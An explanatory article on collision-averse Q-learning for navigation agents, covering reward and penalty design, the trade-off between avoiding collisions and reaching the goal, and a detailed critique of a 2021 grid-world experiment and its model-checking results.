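# Collision-averse Q-learning and its cost in reaching the goal

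## Q-learning, the collision task and the ways an episode can end

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error using numerical rewards. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989. It suits problems where nobody can specify in advance how the world responds to each action, which is often the case when steering a robot among people or obstacles.

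Collision-averse Q-learning refers to versions of Q-learning that put avoiding collisions ahead of reaching the destination. Agents trained this way often collide less, but they also often reach the destination less, because they wait, circle or turn back until the time for the attempt runs out. Some of these failures are necessary to avoid collisions and some are not, and a few definitions are needed to distinguish them.

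### The task

In its simplest form, the task takes place on a grid. The agent must get from one cell to another, while walls, pillars or moving objects occupy some of the cells between them. The *state* is what the agent observes before choosing an action, such as its own position and the contents of the neighbouring cells. The *actions* are moving up, down, left or right and, in some versions, staying put. After each action, the agent receives a number called the *reward* and observes a new state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and a step limit ends attempts that run too long.

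*On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) used a typical set of rewards for a grid with a moving adversary. The agent received −1 for each step onto an ordinary cell, +100 at the goal and −100 for a collision. An episode ended at the goal, at a collision or after 100 steps, and reaching the step limit brought no further penalty.

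### The update

The agent keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. This number, the Q-value Q(s, a), is its current estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking actions from then on. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the resulting state, and a′ ranges over the actions available there, so the maximum is the highest Q-value in the new state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies reward that comes one step later. The sum r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) is the update target, and the bracket is the gap between that target and the current estimate. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap a single update closes. If the step ended the episode, no reward follows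 and the target is r.

Suppose the Q-value of moving right from some cell is 40, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The agent moves right, lands on an empty cell and receives −1. The best Q-value in the new cell is 60. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 60 = 53, and the Q-value of moving right rises to 40 + 0.1 × (53 − 40) = 41.3.

If something else moves into that cell and the agent hits it, the target is −100, and the entry drops to 40 + 0.1 × (−100 − 40) = 26. The collision lowers the entry by 14, whereas the uneventful step raised it by 1.3, and the agent needs seven uneventful repeats to bring the entry back to 40. Over a long run with a slowly shrinking learning rate, the entry settles at the average of the two targets, weighted by how often each occurs. If one move in ten ends in a collision, that average is 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 53 = 37.7. Plain Q-learning therefore takes collisions into account in proportion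 to their probability.

Discounting also reduces the penalty for stalling. Without discounting, a hundred steps at −1 add up to −100, the same as a collision. With γ = 0.9, the same steps add up to only about −10 when discounted to the start of the episode, a tenth of the penalty for an immediate collision.

The *greedy action* is the one with the highest Q-value in the current state. An agent that always took it would learn little about the alternatives, so the usual practice during training is to take a random action with some small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A collision-averse agent is likely to violate the last condition. If it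 gives up on a corridor after a few early crashes, it learns nothing more about the corridor, even if the corridor is nearly always clear.

The Q-learning target takes the maximum over next actions, so the Q-values describe an agent that acts greedily from then on and leave out the collisions its random moves will cause. An agent whose best route runs close to a hazard may therefore crash often in training but hardly at all once exploration is off, so collision counts from training and testing measure different things.

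### Arrivals, collisions and timeouts

An episode of this kind can end at the goal, in a collision, or at the step limit. The shares of episodes that end in these three ways are, in order, the *arrival rate* (which many papers call the success rate), the *collision rate* and the *timeout rate*. Crowd-navigation research, which studies robots moving among pedestrians, uses similar measures. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) defines each rate as the number of test episodes with that outcome divided by the total number of test episodes, with a limit of 50 seconds.

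The collision rate alone is a poor guide to how well an agent works. Here are two invented agents:

| Invented agent | Arrivals | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| B | 8% | 2% | 90% |

They look equal if you read only the middle column. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) distinguish *safety*, never entering a failure state, from *liveness*, eventually completing the task. They point out that a robot can usually stay safe by never moving.

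Published results often omit the timeout rate. *TASC* (Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with six earlier crowd-navigation methods, five of which had no reported timeout rate. The sixth, MODSRL, timed out in 12.8% of episodes with ten pedestrians and 38.2% with fifteen in its randomised test environment. By contrast, TASC, a simulated service robot, timed out in fewer than 0.5% of episodes at every crowd size, but its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% with five people in the room to 17.4% with ten. The robot used a different learning algorithm from Q-learning. Its reward scheme deducted 50 points for a timeout, the same as for a collision, and Malmir and colleagues think the low timeout rate and the high collision rate most plausibly come from the same incentives.

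Their tests also show that stopping does not always make the robot safer. They added a rule that set its forward speed to zero whenever a cautious estimate predicted contact in less than two seconds. With ten pedestrians, timeouts rose from 0.4% to 14.0%, and collisions rose from 17.4% to 30.9% because the simulated pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. Real people would presumably step around it more often, and the authors regard a temporary stop as the safer failure outside the simulator. Still, a high timeout rate does not prove that an agent is any safer.

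The three rates add up to one only when a collision ends the episode. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a collision does not end the episode, so the robot can drive through a pillar and still reach its goal. The success rate stays near 100% even for a policy that collides in 80% of episodes. The study therefore reports a "safe success rate", the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal without a collision.

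Travel times need similar care. *OASIS* (2026), a study of mobile-robot navigation, usefully reports success, collision and timeout rates together, but like most work in the field it averages travel time over successful episodes only. An agent that gives up on every hard crossing can therefore have a very low mean time. Time limits also differ (20 seconds in TASC, 25 for MODSRL), so an episode that timed out in one study might have counted as a late success in another.

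### Unavoidable cost and over-caution

Agent B timed out in 90% of its episodes, perhaps because most of them had no safe route, or perhaps because safe routes existed and B did not take them.

Hsu and colleagues define three sets of states. The *safe set* contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure indefinitely. The *reach set* contains those from which it can reach the goal, whatever it hits on the way. The *reach-avoid set* contains those from which it can reach the goal without failing first. A state can belong to the first two sets but not the third. For example, an agent facing a barrier that runs from wall to wall can stay safe by standing still or reach the goal by crashing through the barrier, but it cannot reach the goal without crashing.

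Every agent that starts outside the reach-avoid set and refuses to collide will fail to reach the goal, which is an unavoidable loss from staying safe. A
 milder unavoidable loss occurs when a safe route exists but is longer, so the agent still arrives but takes more steps and earns less reward. The step limit can turn this delay into a failure. If the shortest safe route takes 120 steps and the limit is 100, every agent that avoids collisions times out. *Over-caution* is the remaining case, in which a safe route exists and fits within the limit, but the agent does not take it.

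In many environments, no route is perfectly safe because outcomes depend partly on chance. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk as the probability that an agent following a given policy ever enters an error state. They then look for the policy with the highest return among those whose risk stays below a user-chosen threshold. If the threshold is strict enough, there may be no such policy. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safety and liveness into a single quantity, a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely.

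Once a tolerated collision rate is set, an agent's over-caution is the best arrival rate any policy could achieve at that collision rate, minus the agent's own arrival rate. The best achievable rate is rarely known, but a second agent's results can provide a lower bound. If A and B faced the same starts and obstacles, A's results show that 94% arrivals are possible at 2% collisions, so B, with 8% arrivals, is over-cautious by at least 86 points. If B instead worked in a building where nine in ten doors were locked, its 8% might be close to the best possible.

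*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both unavoidable loss and loss from over-caution. Its grid maze has two routes to the goal. The short route has a low average cost but a small probability of a cost far above the safety limit. The long route earns less reward, but its fixed cost is within the limit. A risk-neutral agent took the short route. A risk-averse agent should take the long one, and the reward it gives up by doing so is the unavoidable loss. But the risk-averse agent they tested took neither route and never reached the goal, at least when the chance of the bad outcome on the short route was low enough. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to timid exploration, which left the agent with an inflated estimate of the long route's cost. This loss came from over-caution, since the long route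 met the safety limit.

### Where caution enters

A designer can build caution into any of four parts of the method:

- The reward can include a larger collision penalty, or a charge for coming close to an obstacle.
- The action choice can pass through an action filter, a rule that replaces or forbids an action that it judges to lead to a collision.
- The update target can give bad possible outcomes more weight than their probability, where plain Q-learning takes the average.
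- A second learned value can estimate the probability of a later collision, and the agent can then refuse actions for which that estimate is too high.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

Authors in this field use "conservative" in two senses, sometimes in the same paragraph. One is avoiding hazards. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues use this sense when they call their modified Q-learning conservative, because on their six-by-six grid the agent avoided the adversary at the expense of reaching the goal.

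The other is a way of estimating values and need not involve hazards. An agent that learns only from recorded data cannot check a high Q-value by trying the action. The maximum in the update target then tends to select whichever unfamiliar action is most overestimated. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, counter this by training Q-values to err on the low side, so that the estimated value of a policy does not exceed its true value. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also explains the name as a remedy for Q-learning's optimism bias.

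An agent with conservative value estimates can still drive recklessly. If the recorded drivers cut close past every pillar, the wide detour is an unfamiliar action, and lowering the values of unfamiliar actions makes the agent less likely to take it.

In practice, the usages overlap. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) warns that Q-values which are too pessimistic lead to an "overly conservative policy", where the adjective describes the behaviour instead of the estimate. The two usages nearly coincide in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026). The agent has no list of hazards and has to infer what is safe from expert demonstrations, so a state that the experts never visited counts as possibly unsafe. A "very conservative" policy in this paper avoids states missing from the demonstrations,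 whether or not a collision is possible there.

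## A grid-world test in which collisions stopped and the goal was not reached

In the 2021 experiment by Nouwou Mindom and colleagues, a small change in how a Q-learning agent chose its actions cut collisions with a moving adversary from about two in five episodes to almost none. The agent still failed to reach its goal in nearly every episode, but the agent without the change did not reach the goal either. The figures therefore support only part of the team's conclusion that the agent avoided the adversary but gave up the goal to do so.

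### The grid and the adversaries

The grid is six by six. The agent starts in the upper left corner, cell (0,0), and must reach the lower right corner, cell (5,5). It can move up, down, left or right but cannot wait. The shortest route takes ten moves. The rewards (−1 per step, +100 at the goal, −100 for a collision) and the 100-step limit are those described earlier. Each run lasted 2,000 episodes, and the reported results are averages over 50 runs.

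Two of the adversaries patrolled near the goal on fixed routes, one over three cells and the other over five. Both routes included (5,4) and (4,5), the only cells from which the agent could step into the goal, so it had to cross a patrolled cell to get there. The third adversary learned by Q-learning, as the agent did. It received a reward of 100 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and started in the same corner as the agent.

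When neither side could see its surroundings, the agent collided with the learning adversary in 86% of the last 100 training episodes, with the three-cell patrol in 40% and with the five-cell patrol in 20%. Letting the agent see the neighbouring cells reduced collisions to zero with the five-cell patrol and to 7% with the three-cell patrol. No further defences were tried against either patrol.

When the agent could see the learning adversary, it still collided in 41% of episodes. The rate was 39% when the adversary could also see, so sight gave the adversary no advantage. The defences were tested against the adversary without sight, so their baseline should be 41%. The 86% collision rate is for an agent that could not see the adversary, and using it as the baseline would make the defences look about twice as effective.

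### The modified rule

Even the agent described as undefended has a limited way to avoid the adversary. If its greedy action would lead into an adversary it can see, it lowers that action's value in a second Q-table, kept for such encounters, and chooses again. One correction may not change the choice. In the earlier worked example, a collision lowered a Q-value only from 40 to 26. If the lowered value is still the highest available, the agent walks into the adversary.

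The modified rule removes that possibility. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It draws a random number. If the number is below the exploration probability ε, it takes a random action without checking where the action leads.
2. Otherwise, it picks the greedy action.
3. If the adversary is in the cell to which the greedy action leads, the agent drops that action and takes the one with the second-highest Q-value.

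The collision check changes only the agent's greedy choices. Random exploratory moves are unprotected, and the update is the same as in ordinary Q-learning. The agent therefore learns nothing from avoiding a collision. The blocked action keeps its high Q-value, so the agent will try it again on its next visit. The check also covers only the adversary's current position, so if both move in the same step, the adversary can enter the cell the agent has just chosen.

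In most of the grid, this rule should delay the agent very little. Moving right and moving down both bring it one step closer to the goal, and a single adversary can block only one of them. If the Q-values are accurate, the second-best action is as good as the best. On the bottom row and in the right-hand column, only one move leads towards the goal, so a blocked agent has to turn away, and taking the second-best action can send it into endless loops. But an occasional detour of a few steps should not stop an agent with 90 steps to spare from reaching the goal.

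### Results against the learning adversary

The authors compared the rule with two defences that add to the reward instead. The first, distance shaping, is meant to reward progress towards the goal. The second uses the probability of avoiding a collision in each cell, which the agent estimates as the share of its past moves into that cell without a collision.

The adversary earned 100 per collision and nothing otherwise, so dividing its recorded cumulative reward by 100 gives the number of collisions in a run.

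| Agent | Final collision rate | Cumulative reward | Reward per episode | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.41 | −208,903 | −104.5 | 766 |
| Modified rule | 0.00 | −200,477 | −100.2 | 1.4 |
| Distance shaping | 0.05 | +45,240 | +22.6 | 100 |
| Shaping by collision probability | 0.30 | −126,488 | −63.2 | 633 |

The rule nearly eliminated collisions throughout training, including the early episodes, when an agent usually has most of its accidents. Distance shaping left a few collisions but was the only defence with a positive total reward.

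### Estimating arrivals from the rewards

The paper does not report arrival or timeout rates, but the rewards allow an estimate. Reaching the goal by the shortest route gives a total reward of 91, from nine steps at −1 each and a tenth step worth +100. A timeout gives about −100. A collision gives −100, minus 1 for each step before it.

The modified agent averaged −100.2 per episode and collided only once or twice per run, so almost every episode must have timed out. That average is slightly lower than would be possible if each timeout scored exactly −100. The average reward in the last episode was −101, so the program may have counted one step more than the stated limit. If each timeout scored −101, the average is consistent with the agent reaching the goal about eight times in 2,000 episodes by the shortest route, or fewer than twenty times if it arrived slowly.

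For distance shaping, suppose that every arrival earned 91 and every other episode −100. The arrival rate x then satisfies 91x − 100(1 − x) = 22.6, so x = 0.64. Collisions ended 5% of episodes, which leaves about 31% for timeouts. The estimate is rough. The true arrival rate could be higher because slow arrivals earn less than 91, or lower if the reported rewards include the shaping bonus. The same calculation gives about 19% arrivals for shaping by collision probability.

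It is harder to tell how often the undefended agent reached the goal, because the reward lost in a collision depends on when it happens. The agent's total reward is consistent with never reaching the goal if its collisions came after about ten steps on average. If they came later, it could have reached the goal in some training episodes. In the last episode, it probably did not reach the goal in any of the 50 runs. The average reward was −101.5 with a standard deviation of 0.86, and reaching the goal in a single run would have pushed the standard deviation above 25.

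The rule prevented about 765 collisions per run but improved the cumulative reward by only 4%, because an agent loses 101 points for a collision on the second step and about 100 for a timeout. The two agents would therefore look equally bad if compared only by cumulative reward.

The agent itself learns from discounted rewards, and there the comparison can come out very differently. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a useful check, which compares a successful trip, a crash halfway and standing still. The indifference point is the probability of success p at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying put:

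G(still) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for each outcome. On this grid, without discounting, stalling earns −100, success 91 and a collision on the fifth step −104, so p is about 2%. The agent should therefore head for the goal even if it expects to crash 97 times in 100. With γ = 0.9, the three values become −10, 32.6 and −69, and p rises to 58%, so the agent should stall unless its chance of reaching the goal is higher than that. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues do not state their discount factor, so their rewards could have encouraged either stalling or heading for the goal despite a very high risk of collision.

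### Model checking

The authors then looked for formal guarantees using PRISM, a widely used program for probabilistic model checking. This method calculates the probability of an event from a mathematical model of a system, whereas a simulation estimates it from repeated trials. After training, they represented each agent as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The states were the 36 cells of the grid, and they derived the probabilities from the agent's Q-values.

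They checked three properties:

- P1, written P>=1 [G F goal], asks whether the agent is certain to keep reaching the goal. F stands for "eventually" and G for "always". In PRISM's *The P operator*, a page of the program's manual, the combination G F means that something happens infinitely often.
- P2, written P=? [F<=100 goal], asks for the probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps.
- P3, written P=? [F goal], asks for the probability of reaching it at all, with no step limit.

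| Agent | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | False | 0 | 0 |
| Distance shaping | True | 0.1 | 1 |
| Shaping by collision probability | False | 0 | 0 |
| Modified rule | False | 0 | 0 |

If P3 is 0, then P2 must be 0 and P1 must be false, so each of the three failing rows contains only one result. That result is strong because, in a finite chain, the probability is exactly 0 only if no sequence of possible moves leads from the start to the goal.

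For distance shaping, P3 = 1 means that the agent would reach the goal if it had unlimited time. Real episodes stopped after 100 steps, so P2 is the relevant measure of arrival, and it is only 10%. That is hard to reconcile with the 64% estimated from the rewards. The chain may represent the agent poorly, because turning Q-values into probabilities can give real weight to moves that a greedy agent would rarely make, and because the chain omits the adversary's position, which the agent's choices depend on.

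The larger problem is that none of the three properties involves collisions. The paper presents the results as safety guarantees, but an agent that collided with the adversary on its way to the goal could satisfy all three. A more suitable property would be P=? [!collision U goal], the probability that the agent reaches the goal without a collision. To check it, the chain needs a state for every combination of agent and adversary positions, or 36 × 36 = 1,296 states on this grid.

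Current tools can calculate an agent's risk of collision directly. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) built a chain with 15,625 states for an agent and two moving obstacles on a grid. They found that their agent, trained with a different learning algorithm, had an 84% chance of colliding within 100 steps.

Even a well-built chain would be of limited use against an adversary that keeps learning. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, an agent's expected return can change when another agent updates its policy, even if its own policy stays the same. The usual convergence guarantees for a single learner, including the one Watkins and Dayan proved for Q-learning, then no longer apply. A probability calculated after episode 2,000 may be wrong after the adversary's next update.

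### Errors in the shaping formulas and the tables

Both shaping methods add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The potential φ is a rough score of how good a state is, and shaping of this form does not change which policy is best. For distance shaping, Nouwou Mindom and colleagues print φ as the Manhattan distance to the goal, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps that remain. If φ is used as printed, and ignoring discounting, a step towards the goal would lose one point and a step away would gain one.

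The sign in the printed formula should be reversed. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the paper that introduced the method, gives the potential for a similar grid as minus the distance, divided by 0.8 because moves there succeed only about 80% of the time. A University of Queensland textbook chapter uses a potential that rises to 1 at the goal. In its worked example, a step towards the goal receives a reward of 0.12 and a step away receives a penalty of 0.24. Distance shaping was the most successful defence in the experiment, so the program probably used the right sign and only the printed formula is wrong.

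The potential for the other method looks wrong too. The paper defines it as the reward at a cell multiplied by the probability of avoiding a collision there. The reward on an ordinary cell is −1, so a cell where the agent has never collided has a potential of −1, and a cell where it collides half the time has −0.5. The more dangerous cell therefore has the higher potential. The effect is also tiny, at most about one point on ordinary cells, compared with 100 for a collision. The paper attributes the method's poor results to the adversary's movement, which makes past collisions a bad guide to the next one. That is plausible, but the formula as printed would have done badly even against a predictable adversary.

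Some of the averages do not match the stated 50 runs. In the last undefended episode, the learning adversary's average reward was 28.57. Each run contributes either 0 or 100, so an average over 50 runs must be an even whole number. Two collisions in seven runs would give 28.57, and the printed standard deviation of 48.79 also fits seven runs. The undefended baseline may rest on far fewer runs than the results for the defences. Another entry has a standard deviation of 681, which is too large for a reward that stays between about −200 and 100.

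These problems make the smaller differences hard to trust, but the main contrast, between frequent collisions and almost none, is too large to result from rounding or labelling errors.

### Did avoiding the adversary cost the agent its arrivals?

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues illustrate their explanation with one path, on which the agent was heading for the goal, saw the adversary, turned aside and never reached the goal. This shows how avoidance could prevent an arrival. The rule turned collisions into timeouts, but the goal probability was 0 both with and without it, so the experiment does not show that the rule prevented any arrivals.

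The undefended agent had no general difficulty with the grid. Against the three-cell and five-cell patrols, it finished with cumulative rewards of +45,235 and +28,975, which correspond to reaching the goal roughly 64% and 60% of the time. It stopped reaching the goal when the learning adversary replaced the patrols, even without the modified rule.

An avoidance rule can even increase how often an agent reaches the goal. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, trained Q-learning agents on three larger grids, each with one obstacle that moved up and down. When a classifier labelled a position dangerous, the agent stopped following its Q-values or exploring and either waited or stepped out of the obstacle's path. On the hardest grid, the collision rate during training fell from 28.7% to 6.2%,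 and the arrival rate rose from 67.9% to 86.0%. The remaining episodes timed out, and their share rose from 3.4% to 7.8%, so the rule caused some stalling, but timeouts rose much less than collisions fell.

That test was easier because the obstacle did not learn, the agent always knew the obstacle's height on the grid, and the agent could wait for it to pass. Its rule also covered random exploration, which the 2021 rule did not. The result shows that an agent can get better at both avoiding collisions and reaching the goal, but not that it would have done so against an adversary that learns to intercept it.

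Some evidence also supports the paper's account. The adversary learned only from collisions and had just one or two per run against the modified agent, so it probably never became a skilled pursuer, yet the agent still almost never reached the goal. On an empty grid of this size, an agent moving at random would need about 170 steps on average to cross from corner to corner, so it would arrive within 100 steps in a fair share of episodes. The modified agent did much worse, arriving in fewer than twenty of 2,000. The rule may therefore have replaced collisions with a new kind of failure. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) reports a similar result, in which an agent got stuck in one of two small grids when a simple safety rule replaced its unsafe moves with a stop.

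Whatever the cause, most of the lost arrivals were probably avoidable. The distance-shaped agent reached the goal in roughly 64% of episodes while colliding in 5%. If a designer would accept a 5% collision rate, the modified agent's excess caution lowered its arrival rate by about 64 percentage points. This assumes that the two agents faced equally difficult adversaries, which is doubtful. Each adversary learned from its own opponent, and the one facing the distance-shaped agent had about 70 times as many collisions to learn from. This should have made the distance-shaped agent's task harder, so the comparison, if anything, understates the modified agent's shortfall.

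Two further tests would have helped to identify the cause. The first would have been to run the modified rule against the patrols, where the undefended agent did reach the goal. A drop in arrivals there would have been good evidence against the rule. The second would have been to combine the rule with distance shaping, to see whether an agent with a stronger incentive to approach the goal would find its way back after stepping aside.

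## Choosing the size and reach of the collision penalty

On the six-by-six grid, the modified rule kept the collision penalty at −100 and changed only how the agent chose actions. Designers more often start by changing the penalty itself, either by making it larger or by penalizing the agent for coming close to an obstacle.

### How a penalty spreads through the Q-values

Q-learning carries a penalty backwards one step at a time. If a robot steps onto ice and slides into a wall three steps later, whatever it does on the way, the first crash lowers the Q-value of only the last action. The update target uses the best action available in a cell, so the value of the cell before the wall falls only after the robot has crashed with every action there. Only then do Q-values in the previous cell start to fall. It can take many crashes before the penalty reaches the step onto the ice, which was the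 only decision that could have prevented the crash. Discounting also shrinks the penalty on the way. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of −100 is worth −73 three steps earlier and −12 twenty steps earlier.

The penalty does not spread to earlier cells if the robot can still turn away. In a cell beside a pillar, driving into the pillar has a Q-value of −100, but driving past it may have a Q-value of 60, and the target for the previous cell uses the 60. An agent with accurate Q-values therefore has no reason to keep its distance from a pillar that it can reliably avoid. But if every move beside the pillar has a 10% probability of slipping into it, the best action there is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44, and every route past the pillar loses some of its value.

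### Penalties that are too small or too large

When a collision ends the episode, the agent avoids the penalties for further steps, so crashing can be the best policy if the collision penalty is small. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of four cells. From the start, one action leads into an unsafe cell, which ends the episode. The other leads to a safe cell and, one move later, to the goal. Each move has a reward of −1, so crashing gives a total of −1 and reaching the goal gives −2. The agent should therefore crash unless the collision penalty is greater than 2.

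Something similar may have happened to the simulated robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*. The arm had to reach past two pillars, and the reward deducted 0.2 for each step inside one. It learned with PPO, a policy-gradient method that adjusts action probabilities directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the agent ended up colliding every time. The author treats this as a failure to learn. A likely contributor is that a crash incurred the 0.2 penalty only once and ended the distance and time penalties that applied on all other steps.

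A large penalty should not keep an agent away from a safe route, because the penalty doesn't change the value of a route without collisions. But it can stop the agent from moving at all when every route carries some risk. Suppose that crossing a corridor ends in a collision 5% of the time and is otherwise worth 50. Waiting gives a reward of −1 per step, which adds up to −10 over an endless wait with γ = 0.9. For a collision penalty of size P, crossing is worth 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × P. If P is 100, crossing is worth 42.5 and the agent should cross. If P is 2,000, crossing is worth −52.5 and the best policy is to wait forever. That policy is too cautious only if the designer would have accepted a 5% collision rate.

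The agent should always cross if P is below 1,150 and never cross if it is above. At exactly 1,150, always crossing, never crossing and any mixture of the two are equally good. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) describes this as a general problem with using a fixed penalty to hold risk at a chosen level. The one penalty that allows a mixture also makes everything from excessive caution to constant failure optimal. Some methods instead adjust the penalty's weight during training to meet a risk limit, but *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that under hard limits, existing methods either break the limit or lose most of their task performance.

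Large penalties also slow learning. In the earlier worked example, the agent had to repeat the action seven times without a collision to recover from a penalty of −100. With a penalty of −1,000, the same collision lowers the Q-value from 40 to −64, and the agent needs 21 repeats. If another action now has a higher Q-value, the agent will repeat this one only when it explores. With four actions and ε = 0.1, it takes any given action at random on one visit in 40, so recovery takes about 840 visits to that state.

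Sometimes a small penalty is enough. Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024), in *The One RING*, trained a single navigation model for many different robot bodies, first by imitating expert routes and then with a version of PPO. The reward for finding the target object was 10, each step cost 0.01, and a collision only wasted time. Adding a collision penalty of just 0.1 had these effects across 2,000 simulated robots in 2,000 scenes:

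| | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| Collision rate | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| Episodes without any collision | 46.9% | 60.6% |

The model's success rate fell by 1.3 points, while its share of collision-free episodes rose by almost 14 points. It probably helped that the agent could already navigate when reinforcement learning began, and that the expert routes it had imitated kept away from obstacles. A Q-learning agent that starts with an empty table has neither advantage.

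### A bound that rules out collisions

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large a penalty must be for the best policy never to collide. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop. It has not hit anyone yet, but no action can now prevent the collision, so they call its state *irrecoverable*. An unsafe action is one that leads to a collision or to an irrecoverable state. The penalty has to give every unsafe action a lower Q-value than any safe action in the same state, which it does if

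C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

The symbols mean the following:

- C is the charge for a collision. In this model a collision traps the agent, which then receives −C on every step for ever.
- r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a single ordinary step.
- γ is the discount factor.
- H is the largest number of steps that can pass between an unsafe action and the collision it leads to.

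The proof compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one. At best, an unsafe action yields r_max for H steps and −C on every step after that, for a discounted total of [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ). After a safe action, the agent can avoid collisions forever, so at worst it receives r_min on every step, for a discounted total of r_min / (1 − γ). Requiring the unsafe total to be smaller and solving for C gives the bound.

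With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, γ^H is 0.590 for H = 5, so C must exceed 2 / 0.590 − 1, or about 2.4. For H = 20, γ^H is 0.122, and C must exceed 15.45. An agent that cannot stop quickly needs a much larger penalty because discounting removes most of the penalty's weight before it reaches the action that caused the collision.

These figures look small next to typical penalties because the agent incurs C on every later step. If the collision ends the episode instead, the equivalent one-off penalty is C / (1 − γ), about 24 for H = 5 and 155 for H = 20. The horizon matters less when the discount factor is closer to 1. With γ = 0.99, the one-off penalty rises only from about 110 to 145 over the same range.

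The guarantee covers avoiding collisions, but not reaching the goal. The safe behaviour in the proof earns the minimum reward forever, so an agent that never sets off would also satisfy the guarantee. If a safe route exists, whether the best policy takes it depends on the rewards for arriving and for waiting, not on C.

The bound also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, where acceptable actions have a collision risk below p and unacceptable ones lead to a collision within H steps with probability at least q. The argument works only if qγ^H is greater than p. With γ = 0.9, H = 5 and unacceptable actions that collide 10% of the time, p would have to be below 5.9%. If acceptable actions are riskier than that, the proof does not give a sufficient penalty. This could easily happen with a robot in a crowd, where even a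 good move carries some risk.

Thomas and colleagues tested a model-based algorithm rather than Q-learning. It learns a model of how the robot moves and uses simulated experience from that model to train a separate network that chooses actions. As it observes new rewards, it recalculates C from the bound. On four simulated running and walking robots, where a violation usually meant falling over, it matched or beat the rewards of several earlier safe-learning methods with far fewer violations. When the team set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward.

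### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues base their penalty on the size of the environment and on how much the agent's actions matter there. They call it the Minmax penalty and define it as the reward for entering an unsafe state:

R̄ = min { R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C }

R_min and R_max are again the smallest and largest rewards. D is the *diameter*, the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and policies. C now stands for *controllability*. For each pair of policies, we find the largest difference, over all states, between their probabilities of avoiding the hazard. C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. It is 1 if the agent's choices fully determine the outcome and close to 0 if the outcome is almost entirely chance. The definition makes sense only if it excludes pairs of equally safe policies, since C would otherwise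 be 0 on almost any grid.

The product (R_max − R_min) × D is the most that one policy could gain over another in ordinary rewards before the episode ends, and the penalty has to outweigh that gain. The formula divides by C because a safer policy that lowers the collision probability by only 0.1 avoids only a tenth of the penalty on average, so the penalty must be ten times as large.

In the deterministic four-cell chain, D is 2 and C is 1, which gives a penalty of −2 and agrees with the direct calculation. Nangue Tasse and colleagues then add a probability p that a move goes wrong. At the start, a wrong move takes the agent to the other of the two cells, and in the safe cell it leaves the agent where it is. With p = 0.9, an agent in the safe cell takes ten steps on average to reach the goal, which makes crashing attractive as a way to avoid those steps. The formula gives a penalty of −12.5,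 but a direct comparison of the two policies shows that any penalty below −11 is enough.

The paper's further claim that any penalty smaller than the formula's value produces an unsafe policy is too strong. With p = 0.25, the formula gives −4, but a penalty of −2.4 already makes the safer action the better one. The Minmax penalty is therefore better understood as a sufficient value than as the smallest one that works. The difference matters because larger penalties slow learning.

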